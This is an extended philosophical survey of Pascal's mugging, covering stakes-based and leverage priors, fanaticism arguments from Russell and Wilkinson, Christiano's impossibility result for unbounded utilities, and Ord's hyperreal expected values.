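A prior that depends on the stakes assigns a hypothesis a low probability because of how much the agent would gain or lose if it were true. Critics object that the facts do not depend on anyone's utility function. Whether the man in the alley controls a simulation depends on what he is and where he comes from, and an agent's concern for the people inside the simulation is no evidence about either. On this view, an agent with such a prior infers what is true from what it could bear to be true.

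Yudkowsky suspected himself of wishful thinking from the start. In *Pascal's Mugging* he asked how he knew to look for reasons why the calculation must be wrong, when a mind that worked strictly by the complexity prior would have accepted the answer. In a dialogue in *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger asks whether Yudkowsky puts the chance that he is telling the truth at about 1/3^^^3. Yudkowsky says he must, since he isn't handing over the five dollars. If the probability were much higher, the story would dominate his decisions and his expected utilities would not converge. These are reasons for wanting the probability to be low, but they aren't evidence about whether the mugger is telling the truth.

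### Two people with the same evidence

Suppose Ada values every life equally, including simulated ones, while Ben cares nothing for people in simulations. They have seen the same evidence. Before considering the stakes, both assign a probability of 10^-20 to the mugger's claim that he will save a googol simulated lives in return for five dollars. Both then divide that probability by 1 plus the number of lives they count as at stake. Ben counts none, so his probability stays at 10^-20, while Ada's falls to about 10^-120.

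They now disagree by a factor of 10^100 about whether a particular man has particular powers, although they have the same evidence. If the mugger produces evidence 10^25 times as likely if his story is true as if it is false, Ben becomes almost certain of the story, at odds of 100,000 to 1. Ada's probability rises only to 10^-95. If she stopped caring about simulated people, she would have to start believing the mugger, even though she had learned nothing new about him.

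A defender can reply that the disagreement is permissible, since many Bayesians allow people with the same evidence to have different priors. But that doesn't explain why someone should find the story less likely the more they care about the people in it.

### Vast goods as well as vast harms

Wishful thinking usually means believing what one would like to be true. Ada would be delighted to learn that five dollars could save a googol lives, but her prior makes her doubt it just as much as she would doubt a threat to kill that many people. Her prior assigns a low probability to anything enormous depending on her, whether good or bad.

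This has an odd consequence for dangers. Suppose Ada considers two hypotheses equally probable before she adjusts for the stakes. On the first, a googol people will die whatever she does. On the second, they will die unless she presses a button. Her act makes no difference under the first hypothesis, so she leaves its probability unchanged, but she divides the probability of the second by a googol. She therefore considers the catastrophe she can't prevent a googol times more probable than the one she can.

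### How people mix value into belief

People seem to let what they care about influence what they believe, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, models this as an unconscious decision in two stages. First, the mind uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each hypothesis. It then uses these probabilities to calculate the expected value of accepting each hypothesis, considering the consequences of accepting it if it is true and if it is false. The person consciously believes the hypothesis with the highest expected value.

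In one of Rigoli's examples, accepting that the climate is changing has a value for a person of 10 if it is and 2 if it isn't. The evidence makes climate change 20% probable, so accepting it has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If accepting that climate change is a hoax has an expected value of 2, the person will believe in climate change, even though the evidence makes it the less probable hypothesis.

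Rigoli compares this with a model in which people give a higher prior to what they want to be true. That model predicts general optimism, for which the evidence is mixed. Fewer studies have tested whether people adjust their estimates to the consequences of being wrong, but the results are more consistent. Rigoli describes a 2009 experiment in which participants read about a child who picks and eats apples in an orchard where some are deadly. They gave a higher probability that the child would pick a poisonous apple if the father could put up a fence after hearing their estimate than if he could do nothing. A prior that penalises high stakes would have the opposite effect, because the child's life depends on the estimate only if the father can act on it.

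A version of Pascal's mugging also arises for the model. Rigoli asks whether it predicts that people would come to believe that Putin is the president of the United States if they were offered a billion dollars to believe it. He avoids this result by assuming that the value of a payoff has an upper bound.

Rigoli presents the model as a description of how people form beliefs, and contrasts it with Pascal's wager, which was meant as advice. He also says researchers still disagree about how much motivation affects belief. Even if the model is right, it can't show that anyone ought to reason this way. But it helps explain the objection to a stakes-based prior. In Rigoli's model, the first stage produces a probability that doesn't depend on the person's values, so one can compare what the evidence supports with what the person finds worthwhile to believe. With a stakes-based prior, values affect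 the probability before any evidence comes in, so this comparison isn't possible.

### The hole in the sky

Yudkowsky's essay takes its title from a person who tells the mugger that the chance of being able to help a googolplex people is about one in a googolplex. The mugger's clothes then turn into black robes full of tiny galaxies. A gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, showing the mugger at a keyboard, and people in the next street scream. When he asks again for the five dollars, the person still refuses, judging the evidence too weak.

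By the person's own prior, this is correct. Overcoming odds of a googolplex to one takes about 3 × 10^100 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky estimates that no evidence a human brain could receive in a century would favour one hypothesis over another by more than 10^(10^26) to 1. This is generous, because he assumes a million bits a second, each with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error, which gives only about 10^(4 × 10^16) to 1. However impressive the display, the chance that the person's neurons rearranged themselves at random to produce the experience of it is greater than one in a googolplex.

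The mugger offers to move the planets and let observatories confirm it, but that wouldn't be enough either. The person is willing to believe that the mugger controls the simulation, but not that he will use his power to save a googolplex people. When the odds against that are a googolplex to one, evidence can't shift them in practice, just as it can't shift certainty.

A defender might accept this on the grounds that nobody will ever see such a hole in the sky. Yudkowsky's second scene involves no magic. The person works at a physics institute, where a colleague has found simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. But the equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy for computation and create about a googolplex people. Whether those people ever exist depends on us, since we could destroy ourselves first. The person therefore concludes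 that the equations must be wrong.

The colleague suggests that her actions may make no difference to the future, because their effects cancel out to the googolth decimal place. The reply is that only about 100 billion people have ever lived, so her share of the influence can hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. That still leaves her with 10^(10^100 − 13) lives, and the data don't help because a petabyte is only about 10^16 bits.

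The stakes-based prior would also distort the choice between theories. Suppose a rival theory makes the same predictions about everything astronomers can observe but adds an arbitrary rule that dark energy can't power a computer. If the rule takes 20 bits to state, a complexity prior makes the rival about a million times less probable than the original. The stakes-based prior makes the original less probable by a factor of around a googolplex, so the physicist should prefer the rival, only because the original would make her actions too important.

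### What the leverage penalty changes

Hanson's version of the penalty makes the agent less stubborn. On his reasoning, it is improbable that the equations are true and the physicist is one of the few people on whom the future depends, but the equations alone are not improbable. If many of the later people would have experiences just like hers, for example in simulations of their ancestors, she can accept the equations and conclude that she is probably one of those later people. But if almost nobody else would have such experiences, having them is strong evidence against the equations.

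An agent who applies the leverage penalty pays the mugger once she has seen the hole in the sky, even though this evidence raises the probability that she can save 3^^^3 people to only 10^9/3^^^3. In Yudkowsky's version, she hands over the money while insisting that the chance the mugger is honest is "so tiny that God couldn't find it with an electron microscope".

Critics take Yudkowsky's unease about this state of mind as a sign that his utility function is really bounded, since someone who valued lives without limit would happily pay for a 10^9/3^^^3 chance of saving 3^^^3 of them. But in his preferred version of the scene, he also pays the five dollars, and offers another twenty if the mugger will consider other requests. He seems to object less to paying than to remaining sure that the man is lying even after the sky has torn open.

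In that version, he would stop applying Bayes' theorem to his old prior and ask whether the prior had been a mistake. He argues that someone who gave a claim a probability of 10^-100 and then saw evidence favouring it by 10^10 to 1 should not settle on 10^-90. People with well-calibrated priors almost never see such evidence, so this person more likely misjudged the prior or the evidence.

The mugger replies that if a hole in the sky would make Yudkowsky take the story seriously, and the evidence it provides can't exceed 10^(10^26) to 1, then his probability must already be at least about 10^-(10^26). With 3^^^3 lives at stake, even that probability easily justifies handing over five dollars. Yudkowsky admits that he is being incoherent but says this is acceptable for a mind with limited computing power. He compares it to giving a theorem a 50% chance of being true, then raising the estimate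 to 91% after seeing a lemma that makes the proof obvious. But he insists that the mugger must show him the evidence and can't just ask him to imagine it.

Critics reply that the comparison works against him. Thinking of the lemma is enough to change one's mind about the theorem. Likewise, someone who thinks about the hole in the sky and realises that seeing it would raise their probability for the mugger's story to one in 1,000 should revise their present estimate. If they give the hole a probability of 10^-12, their present probability for the story must be at least 10^-15. To keep it at 1/3^^^3, they would have to be practically certain they will never see evidence good enough to make them take the story seriously.

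The critics have the stronger argument here. Limited computing power excuses a person for not having thought of a possibility, but Yudkowsky has thought of this one and described how he would respond.

### Doubting the penalty itself

The mugger also asks whether Yudkowsky could make 3^^^3 statements and expect only about one to be wrong. Yudkowsky concedes that he couldn't, but says this can't justify raising the probability of every statement anyone might make, because the probabilities of incompatible hypotheses would then add up to more than 1.

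The probabilities of incompatible hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, but this doesn't force the probability of the mugger's story to be so low. A complexity prior meets this constraint and gives the story a far higher probability. A human also can't consider anywhere near 10^(10^26) incompatible hypotheses, so each one they do consider can have a probability of at least 10^-(10^26).

A dispute in the comments under *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* shows how hard it is to justify even much less extreme probabilities. The commenters were discussing whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. One called the risk negligible because cosmic rays had caused similar collisions at least 10^25 times without destroying the Earth. Another, Scott Alexander, replied that a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight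 through the Earth, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. Physicists had ruled out this danger with calculations about dense stars, but the chance that the original argument contained a mistake was much greater than one in 10^25.

The argument for the leverage penalty could also contain a mistake. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that the penalty is correct and gives the remaining 0.1% to the complexity prior alone, which assigns the googolplex story a probability of 10^-100. The agent's overall probability for the story is then at least 0.001 × 10^-100 = 10^-103, and the expected value of the offer is at least 10^(10^100 − 103) lives. To refuse the mugger, the agent would have to be almost as certain that the penalty is correct as it is that he is lying. Yudkowsky called his proposal recent and weak, and expected readers to find holes in it.

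### Counting people or counting utility

The leverage penalty does better in the case of Ada and Ben, and by this test it is not wishful thinking. The penalty depends on how many people a hypothesis puts in one person's power. Ada and Ben can agree on that number whatever they feel about those people, so both would divide the probability by a googol. The penalty would be just as large if the mugger claimed only that he could change the colour of a googol people's hair, which might matter to neither of them.

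One can still ask why the penalty counts people. Bostrom's mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days to Pascal himself, so a penalty based on the number of other people affected would not apply. Yudkowsky's more general version, which counts nodes in a causal network, does apply, because Pascal's life would contain at least 10^18 days and at most one of them could be the day in the alley that determines all the rest. But if a defender changes what the penalty counts whenever someone devises a mugging it doesn't cover, one may again suspect that its purpose is to avoid paying the mugger. Yudkowsky says that part of the motivation for his picture of reality, in which each world divides a fixed share of existence among its nodes, is that sums over it converge. This is a reason to check whether the counting argument would convince someone who had never heard of the mugger, though it doesn't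 refute the argument.

In Nick Tarleton's variant, quoted in *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, the mugger threatens 3^^^^3 units of disutility without saying how he will create them. If his threat need not involve a vast number of people, or even of nodes, it need not put the agent in a rare position. For example, an agent's utility might be the largest number anyone ever writes down. A mugger who promises to write "3^^^^3" on a piece of paper would then be offering the agent 3^^^^3 units without affecting anyone's fate. A penalty that protects this agent has to depend on utility, not just on the number of people or nodes, which brings back the disagreement between Ada and Ben.

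The variant makes little difference to someone who cares only about lives and counts each one equally. For such a person, a loss of 3^^^^3 units must involve about that many lives, so the leverage penalty still applies. Defenders of the penalty can therefore answer the charge of wishful thinking, but only if they stop claiming that it protects every agent with unbounded utility.

### A world full of copies

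Even someone who counts lives equally may not be justified in applying the penalty. *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, a LessWrong post, continues an argument that begins with this hypothesis. There are 3^^^3 copies of you, and a being from outside the simulation will approach exactly one of them, disguised as an ordinary mugger, and kill all the others if that copy refuses to pay five dollars. No other copy will experience or hallucinate anything similar.

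To the copy in the alley, being the one chosen is a remarkable coincidence. But suppose you are choosing a policy that all your copies will follow. If the hypothesis is true, one of them is certain to meet the mugger, so there is no coincidence to penalise, and the policy of paying is certain to save the rest.

This undermines the earlier proof that complexity and leverage together keep the expected stakes finite. That proof relied on dividing the probability of a hypothesis about N people by N, but an agent that chooses a policy for all its copies has no reason to do that. Without the division, a hypothesis of K bits contributes N × 2^-K lives, which can be arbitrarily large.

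The objection is that one must also consider worlds with just as many copies but no powerful beings. Suppose such a world has N = 3^^^3 copies, and ordinary frauds try the trick on one in 10 billion of them. If five dollars is equivalent to 0.001 lives, a policy of paying loses the equivalent of N × 10^-13 lives there. Refusing is therefore the better policy if this world is more than 10^13 times as probable as the one with the real mugger.

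But there might also be N² copies, N of whom meet real muggers who each control the fate of N others. Paying would then save about N² lives, which outweighs the cost in the previous world however much more probable that world is. A world with N² copies and only frauds reverses the answer again, and one with N³ copies reverses it once more. The post compares this to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … adds up to 0 or 1. The answer depends on where one stops, so neither policy has a higher expected utility.

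A defender can refuse to choose policies for copies and consider only what this one act will achieve. The post answers with a bet. The world is equally likely to contain one person or two, and everyone in it may bet on which. If you care equally about everyone's winnings, you should be willing to risk up to $2 to win $1 on a bet that there are two people. If there are two, the bet pays out twice, so at a $2 stake the expected gain is 1/2 × 2 × $1 = $1 and the expected loss is 1/2 × $2 = $1.

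These are the odds given by the self-indication assumption, which makes a world more probable in proportion to the number of people in it whom you might be. The leverage penalty fits better with the self-sampling assumption, on which you first decide how probable each world is and then treat yourself as a random person in it. That would put the chance that there are two people at one half. So the people who most need the leverage penalty, because they count every life equally, have a reason to bet in a way that removes it. The argument assumes that one should judge a bet by its total effect on everyone who makes it, and a defender of the penalty may reject that.

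One solution the post considers is that everything in the universe shares a fixed total of importance, much like Yudkowsky's shares of existence. Suppose you believe your share is 10^-100 of the total. The mugger can then control at most 10^100 times that share. To affect 3^^^3 times as much, he would need you to be far less important than you thought, and you can ignore him if you give that a probability below 10^-100. But this works by bounding utility, and there may be no fixed total. If there isn't, it seems arbitrary to care less about an experience because of where in the universe it happens.

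## Accepting the mugging: the case for it and what it commits one to

An agent can also keep both its unbounded values and its prior, and do whatever has the highest expected utility, even if that means paying the mugger. Few people defend paying, but some philosophers defend fanaticism, the view that any guaranteed good is worse than a tiny chance of some sufficiently large good.

### Why follow the numbers?

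Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) begins with an everyday case. Kayla has a slight cough, almost certainly from an allergy. She skips her mother's birthday celebration because her grandfather will be there and she might have COVID-19. Her absence disappoints her mother and very probably protects no one, but she seems to have done the right thing.

Fanatics see no point at which this reasoning fails. If a one in 1,000 chance of giving one person a deadly disease is reason enough to miss a party, so is a one in a million chance of giving it to 1,000 people. Each of the 1,000 matters just as much when the others are also in danger. If every further life counts as much as the last, missing the party remains worthwhile as the number of people grows and the chance shrinks in proportion.

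Accepting the mugging can also mean letting many people die. Russell describes Bostrom's 2003 estimate of how many people could live if humanity spread through space. Even on the most conservative version of that estimate, reducing the risk of losing that future by one part in 10^24 would be better than saving 100,000 lives. A donor who acted on this would let 100,000 people die and almost certainly achieve nothing.

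Fanatics reply that our horror at such choices is a poor guide, because we can't grasp how large the numbers are. The shoppers in Atlanta offered no more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000, and nobody can picture a googolplex of people. We are no better with small probabilities. One in 10^16 and one in 10^100 both feel like no chance at all, although the first is 10^84 times as likely.

This may explain why the mugger's offer doesn't tempt us. It is less convincing about the devil's deathbed tickets, because someone can work out exactly what the last ticket is worth and still think it foolish to give up a year of life for it. A fanatic also can't say that maximising expected utility works out better in the long run. At odds of one in 10 quadrillion, Pascal could accept an offer every second for 100 million years and would probably still receive nothing.

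### Multiplying the stakes

The stronger arguments for fanaticism point to problems with rejecting it. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) lists several, including the refusal to make attractive trades, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Another arises when we multiply all the stakes by the same number.

Suppose you would rather have a 99% chance of saving ten people than save one for certain. Multiplying the numbers of people by 100 billion gives a choice between a 99% chance of saving a trillion and saving 100 billion for certain. The two choices have the same structure, so it seems you should gamble in both. An agent with the smooth ceiling gambles in the small case but not in the large one, where the gamble has an expected utility of 0.99 and the certain option has 0.99995.

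An opponent of fanaticism could insist on treating such pairs alike, but the result is even odder. Suppose that no reward at a probability of 10^-30 is better than saving one life for certain, and consider a series of probabilities falling from 1 to 10^-30 in steps as small as you like. If at every step some reward at the lower probability were better than some reward at the higher one, we could scale these comparisons up and link them to reach a reward at 10^-30 that was better than saving one life for certain. We have ruled that out, so at some step no reward at the lower probability, however large, is better than any reward at the higher one, however small.

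So at some step, no reward at the lower probability, however large, is better than any reward at the higher one, however small. If that step is from 50% to 49.9999%, a 49.9999% chance of saving a trillion people is no better than a 50% chance of saving one.

### What happened in the Indus Valley

The argument Wilkinson finds most compelling involves Indology, the study of India's history and culture. Archaeologists know little about how people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, and nothing we do now can affect those people. Wilkinson argues that someone who rejects fanaticism must let uncertainty about these ancient lives affect their choices in an absurd way.

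Suppose a safe option saves one life, and a risky option has a probability p of saving many more. If fanaticism is false, there are choices of this kind in which p is so low that no number of lives makes the risky option better. To keep the arithmetic simple, let p be one in 1,000 and let the risky option save 2,000 people. Suppose too that the Indus Valley may have contained any amount of good or bad, measured in lives. Zero is the most likely amount, and each further unit in either direction is 0.05% less likely than the one before. The argument needs three main premises.

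- **Stochastic dominance.** One option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. When we add the uncertain good in the Indus Valley to both options, the risky one passes this test. For example, the world's total is at least 1 with a probability of 50.019% under the risky option and 50.013% under the safe one. The risky option also does better at every other level, so it is better overall.
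- **Background independence.** If you knew exactly how well people had lived in the Indus Valley, that knowledge would make no difference to which option was better. We assumed that the risky option is not better when considered by itself. It is therefore not better given any particular fact about the valley.
- **Negative reflection.** If an option would not be better whatever you learned in answer to some question, it is not better now. You know that no discovery in the valley would make the risky option better, so it is not better now.

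The first premise makes the risky option better, and the other two together imply that it isn't. Anyone who accepts all three has to drop the assumption that the risky option, considered by itself, is not better. The calculation, which adapts a result by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, works for any p if the risky option saves 2/p people and the uncertainty about the valley is wide enough. It also assumes that good in one place can make up for a loss in another, so that lives saved today and lives lived long ago can be added together.

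To resist the conclusion, an opponent of fanaticism who accepts stochastic dominance and background independence would have to choose the risky option. She would do so knowing that, whatever she dug up in years of excavation, she would no longer consider that option better afterwards. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

### Russell's reply

Russell proves that stochastic dominance and negative reflection together imply that fanaticism is false. Both are premises of the Indology argument for fanaticism, so that argument's premises cannot all be true.

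Fanatics must value gambles like the St Petersburg game above every prize the gamble can give. Suppose the plain version pays 2, 4, 8, … units with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and an independent, richer version pays 4, 8, 16, … with the same probabilities. By stochastic dominance, a ticket for the richer game is better. But if a fanatic learns that the richer game will pay 1,024 units, or any other amount it can pay, they would rather have an unplayed ticket for the plain game. Negative reflection then implies that the richer ticket is not better.

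Negative reflection also conflicts with stochastic dominance for people who think that some goods can't be ranked against each other. Suppose neither a hike nor a show is better than the other, and adding a free sticker to the hike wouldn't make it better than the show. One ticket gives you the hike and a sticker if a coin lands heads, and the show if it lands tails. Another gives you the show on heads and the hike on tails. By stochastic dominance, the first ticket is better, since it offers the same chance of each outing plus a chance of a sticker. But it isn't better given either heads or tails, so negative reflection implies that it isn't better overall.

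One can repair Wilkinson's argument by applying reflection only to questions with finitely many answers. Russell uses such a principle, a version of the sure-thing principle, and shows that, together with background independence and some further assumptions, it implies fanaticism about goods, harms or both.

The smooth ceiling illustrates why. Without a floor, it satisfies background independence, because a known number of distant lives doesn't change how it ranks gambles with lives. But an agent that uses it will accept any sure loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently great one. Mirroring the curve for losses gives it a floor but destroys background independence. Suppose an agent with the mirrored curve can save 10 billion people for certain or take an even chance of saving 20 billion. It takes the certain option if nothing else exists, but gambles if it knows that a distant galaxy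 contains misery equivalent to the loss of 100 billion lives.

So the strong reflection principle counts against fanaticism, while the weak one helps to support it. Russell finds it hard to justify accepting only the weak one, because both rest on the idea that if you know you would reach a judgement after learning more, you should make it now. He thinks every consistent position is very strange and doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false, but he thinks it has lost the simplicity that once made its strangeness easier to accept.

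### The fanatic's distant galaxies

Fanatics often object that if utility has a ceiling, events in a remote galaxy can affect what we should do here. Building on work by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and by Zach Goodsell, Russell shows that fanatics who care only about the total number of happy lives face the same problem.

Suppose a St Petersburg game creates w lives, where w is 2, 4, 8, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. Lottery W creates w lives. Lotteries X and Y depend on w and on one extra coin flip.

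| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | w | w |
| X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2w | 2w |

X creates 1, 3, 7, … lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. W has the same probabilities but creates one more life in each case, so it is better than X, and for the same reason better than Y. If what happens in a distant galaxy never affects which lottery is better here, and vice versa, then running W in both places must be better than running X here and Y there. But however the coins land, both arrangements create twice as many lives as W alone, so neither can be better.

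A fanatic could say that distant events are irrelevant only when the lotteries have finitely many possible outcomes. This view is consistent and is enough to support the objection to a ceiling. But Russell asks why the irrelevance should be restricted to those lotteries. If distant lives don't matter because our choice can't affect them, the number of possible outcomes seems irrelevant.

### From the principle to the alley

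Accepting fanaticism doesn't settle whether to pay the mugger. Someone who accepts every one of the devil's tickets could still refuse to pay the mugger five dollars because she has a sceptical prior.

A fanatic without such a prior also has to consider what else five dollars could do. If a being outside our universe could save 3^^^3 people, there may be other ways to get its help, or to find an equally large source of value. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 10^-30 to saving those people by paying the mugger, and 10^-25 to saving as many by funding research in physics. Funding the research then has 100,000 times the expected value. Naming a bigger number won't help the mugger if the research might achieve that as well. He gets the money only if paying him offers the best chance of a vast reward, which is unlikely given that he claims to have magical powers but needs five dollars.

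This means the agent needn't pay the mugger, but it must put the money and everything else it owns into the best long shot instead of spending any of it on things like lunch. The discussion of *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* includes a reply from the participant who advised an agent with a high utility ceiling to keep its options open and stay sane. That participant thinks the advice is intuitively right without a ceiling too, but says no argument for it works when utilities are unbounded.

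### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan try to preserve both unbounded utility and an ordinary life by arguing that the mugger's offer cancels out. In their dialogue, Pascal first tries a sceptical prior, putting the chance that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss at 1/(1,000,000 × (x + 1,000)), so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger's boss then claims that whenever the mugger promises x days, 2^x of his colleagues silently promise the same. If Pascal gives a probability of 1/2^x to a promise of x days, the expected reward is now infinite, and it stays infinite when he divides it by 1,000 quadrillion to account for his doubts about the story. He could adopt a steeper prior, but he admits he would do so only to avoid the conclusion.

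One of these colleagues might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he refused to pay. Pascal hadn't considered this, but it seems to him no less likely than the mugger keeping his word. The mugger had drawn attention to remote rewards for paying when nobody was thinking about remote rewards for refusing. Once Pascal counts both, they cancel, and he should keep the wallet because it is worth something.

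Hiller and Hasan don't recommend ignoring small probabilities in general. A driver should take into account the slight chance that her car's emissions will do harm, because the emissions are more likely to make things worse than better. Pascal should also take into account the chance that the mugger will knock him out, since Pascal can reduce it by stepping back.

If the wallet is worth one day and the promised reward is 10^18 days, refusing maximises expected utility only if paying raises the probability of getting the reward by at most 10^-18. Pascal's credence in the promise is about 10^-16, so the probabilities of getting the reward by paying and by refusing have to be within 1% of each other. A person might reasonably judge that they are. For a googolplex of days, the two probabilities have to agree to about a googol decimal places, and it is hard to see what could justify believing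 that.

The mugger has said that he rewards people who pay. Hiller and Hasan answer that his wanting a wallet is evidence against his having the powers he claims, because a being who had them would hardly need it. That is a good reason to think he is less likely to have them. But the possible rewards for paying and refusing cancel only if a mugger who had these powers would be exactly as likely to reward refusal as payment. If he were even slightly more likely to reward refusal, Pascal should seek out muggers in order to refuse them.

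They can also say that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one choice than from the other, but this doesn't mean he knows the two expectations are equal. If the remote rewards were exactly equal, a penny would be enough to decide between the options. If the rewards are vast and uncertain and he can't tell which is larger, he has no such reason to let a penny, or even his wallet, decide.

Infinitely many possible rewards make the problem worse, because the result can depend on how we pair them. Suppose paying and refusing each have an endless list of possible rewards, each worth 1 unit in expectation. If we pair the first with the first, the second with the second and so on, the rewards cancel out. If we instead pair the first reward for paying with the second for refusing, the second with the third and so on, refusing comes out 1 unit ahead, because its first reward is left unpaired.

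### A lottery better than itself

Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* derives a contradiction without adding up any utilities. The post assumes only that an agent prefers some lotteries to others and that these preferences have three properties.

- **Antisymmetry.** The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- **Unbounded utilities.** There is an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before. More exactly, the agent would exchange any prize for an even chance of the next prize or a fixed baseline outcome, and would exchange the baseline for an even chance of the baseline or the first prize.
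- **Dominance.** If we replace every part of a lottery with something the agent prefers, it prefers the new lottery, even if there are infinitely many parts.

Suppose a lottery gives the baseline with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8 and so on. We replace each outcome with the even-chance gamble that the agent prefers to it.

| Probability | Original outcome | Replacement, with equal chances |
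|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | baseline | baseline or first prize |
| 1/4 | first prize | baseline or second prize |
| 1/8 | second prize | baseline or third prize |
| 1/16 | third prize | baseline or fourth prize |

By dominance, the agent must prefer the new lottery. But every row gives the baseline with probability 1/2, so the baseline's total probability is still 1/2. The first prize has probability 1/4 (half of 1/2), the second has 1/8 (half of 1/4), and so on. The new lottery is therefore identical to the original, so the agent prefers the lottery to itself, which violates antisymmetry.

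The proof doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, that its preferences are transitive or that it can compare every pair of lotteries. A fanatic can avoid its conclusion by rejecting dominance and treating all lotteries with infinite expectations as equal or incomparable. But then the fanatic has no preference between a 1% chance of a St Petersburg game with a 99% chance of a billion years of torture and the same gamble with the percentages swapped, because both have infinite expectations.

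Several readers suggested excluding such lotteries instead, but that requires a sceptical prior, so it doesn't help someone who accepts the mugging without changing their prior. Christiano replied that, on his actual beliefs, the expected number of happy people already seems to diverge, as the expected payoff does in the St Petersburg game.

One might still dismiss the result on the grounds that infinite gambles cause trouble for every theory, and that principles developed for finite cases may need adjusting. Christiano has said that trying to answer two questions, rather than the impossibility results, turned him against unbounded utility: how valuable it is to speed up technological progress, and how bad it would be if an AI with the wrong goals took over the world. With utility proportional to population, he could get no coherent answers and found no sensible adjustment that would produce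 them.

### Good deals, bad plans

A fanatic can also accept a series of deals that each look good but together make a bad plan. Suppose Pascal plays a St Petersburg game that pays in happy days, and wins 1,024 of them. The mugger then offers to toss a coin. If it lands heads, Pascal exchanges his days for a ticket to play again, and if it lands tails, he loses them. Half a chance of an infinite expectation is better than any finite number of days, so Pascal accepts, and he would have accepted whatever he had won.

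Before he plays, though, Pascal can see that if he plans to take the mugger's offer, he has an even chance of ending up with a ticket like the one he already holds, and otherwise gets nothing. Playing once and keeping the prize stochastically dominates this plan, so he should pay to stop the mugger from making the offer.

He might also pay not to find out what he has won. While the prize is unknown, it is as good as a ticket, so Pascal will refuse to exchange it for the mugger's offer of half a chance of a ticket. Information normally can't make a careful agent's prospects worse, since the agent can always ignore it. Russell uses this idea to defend reflection principles. If you can either take a bet or leave it, planning to take it only if further information shows that it is at least as good as leaving it should be no worse than leaving it whatever you learn, but a fanatic has to deny this.

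Pascal could decide on a plan at the start and stick to it. He would then have to turn down the coin toss even though it had the higher expected utility at that moment. There may also be no best plan. If the devil never stops offering swaps, any plan to stop after some number of swaps is worse than a plan to make one more, but a plan to keep swapping forever leaves no chance of any life.

### Expectations with infinite values

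Some of these problems arise because ordinary mathematics gives the same value, infinity, to every sum that grows without limit. If a St Petersburg ticket has infinite expected utility, so does a half chance of getting one, and an agent comparing expected utilities can't tell that it loses by swapping the ticket for the chance. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) proposes using the hyperreal numbers, which include many different infinite values.

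An endless sequence of ordinary numbers can represent a hyperreal number. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number that Ord calls ω. He takes the value of an infinite sum to be the number that its running totals represent. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, …, so the sum is ω. Those of 2 + 2 + 2 + … are 2, 4, 6, …, so that sum is 2ω.

For the St Petersburg game, Ord goes through the possible utilities in order, multiplies each by its probability and adds up the results. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, rising by 1 at every power of 2. This sequence represents L, the base-2 logarithm of ω rounded down, which is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω.

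A 50% chance of a ticket is now worth L/2, so Pascal can see that planning to accept the coin toss would halve the value of his ticket. The method also improves on the usual treatment of Pascal's original wager. If salvation is worth ω, a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth ω/1,000,000. Wagering for God outright is then a million times better than wagering only if you win a one-in-a-million lottery.

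This view conflicts with the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which requires some chance of salvation to be exactly as good as a St Petersburg ticket. No ordinary probability does this, because any ordinary probability above zero, multiplied by ω, is more than L. Ord says that we can give up the axiom or restate it to allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are smaller than every ordinary positive number.

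He also gives up a version of the sure-thing principle, on which a gamble is never worth more than each of its possible outcomes. The ticket is worth L, which is infinite, but every prize is finite. An agent with a guaranteed good worth slightly less than L should therefore exchange it for the ticket, knowing that it will regret this whatever happens. Giving the ticket a finite value wouldn't help, because a game that stopped after enough tosses would be worth more.

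Christiano's proof still applies with hyperreal values. Replacing every outcome in his lottery with a preferred gamble leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so Ord's method gives the lottery the same value as before. Dominance therefore fails for lotteries with infinitely many parts. However, hyperreal values let an agent abandon dominance without becoming indifferent between all infinite gambles.

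Russell's lotteries cause a further problem. Two copies of W that depend on the same coins create 4, 8, 16, … lives with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. Ord's method values this at 2L − 2, although each copy is worth L by itself. Ord acknowledges that doubling every prize doesn't reliably double the value, and suggests adding up the outcomes in order from worst to best, according to their probabilities. Doubling every prize then doubles the value, but X and Y together are worth about 2 units more than the sum of their separate values, so what happens in the distant galaxy still matters.

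Sums that include both gains and losses may not have a definite sign. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. In the hyperreals, this sum is a positive or a negative infinite number depending on whether the odd or the even places in the sequence are treated as decisive, and nothing in the decision problem determines which to choose. If the agent's beliefs include vast harms as well as vast goods, the difference between paying and refusing could be such a sum, and the agent would still not know what to do.

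Ord accepts that his theory is fanatical, since any chance of a sufficiently great infinite good outweighs every finite good. He doubts that the solution lies in how we value options, and suggests instead that morality may not always require us to choose the best one. Making an enormous sacrifice for a tiny chance of a vast good could then be praiseworthy without being required. This might excuse a donor who saves 1,000 people from malaria instead of funding a long shot. It doesn't help Bostrom's Pascal, because he is offered happy days for himself and wants to know whether the wallet or the promise is worth more to him.

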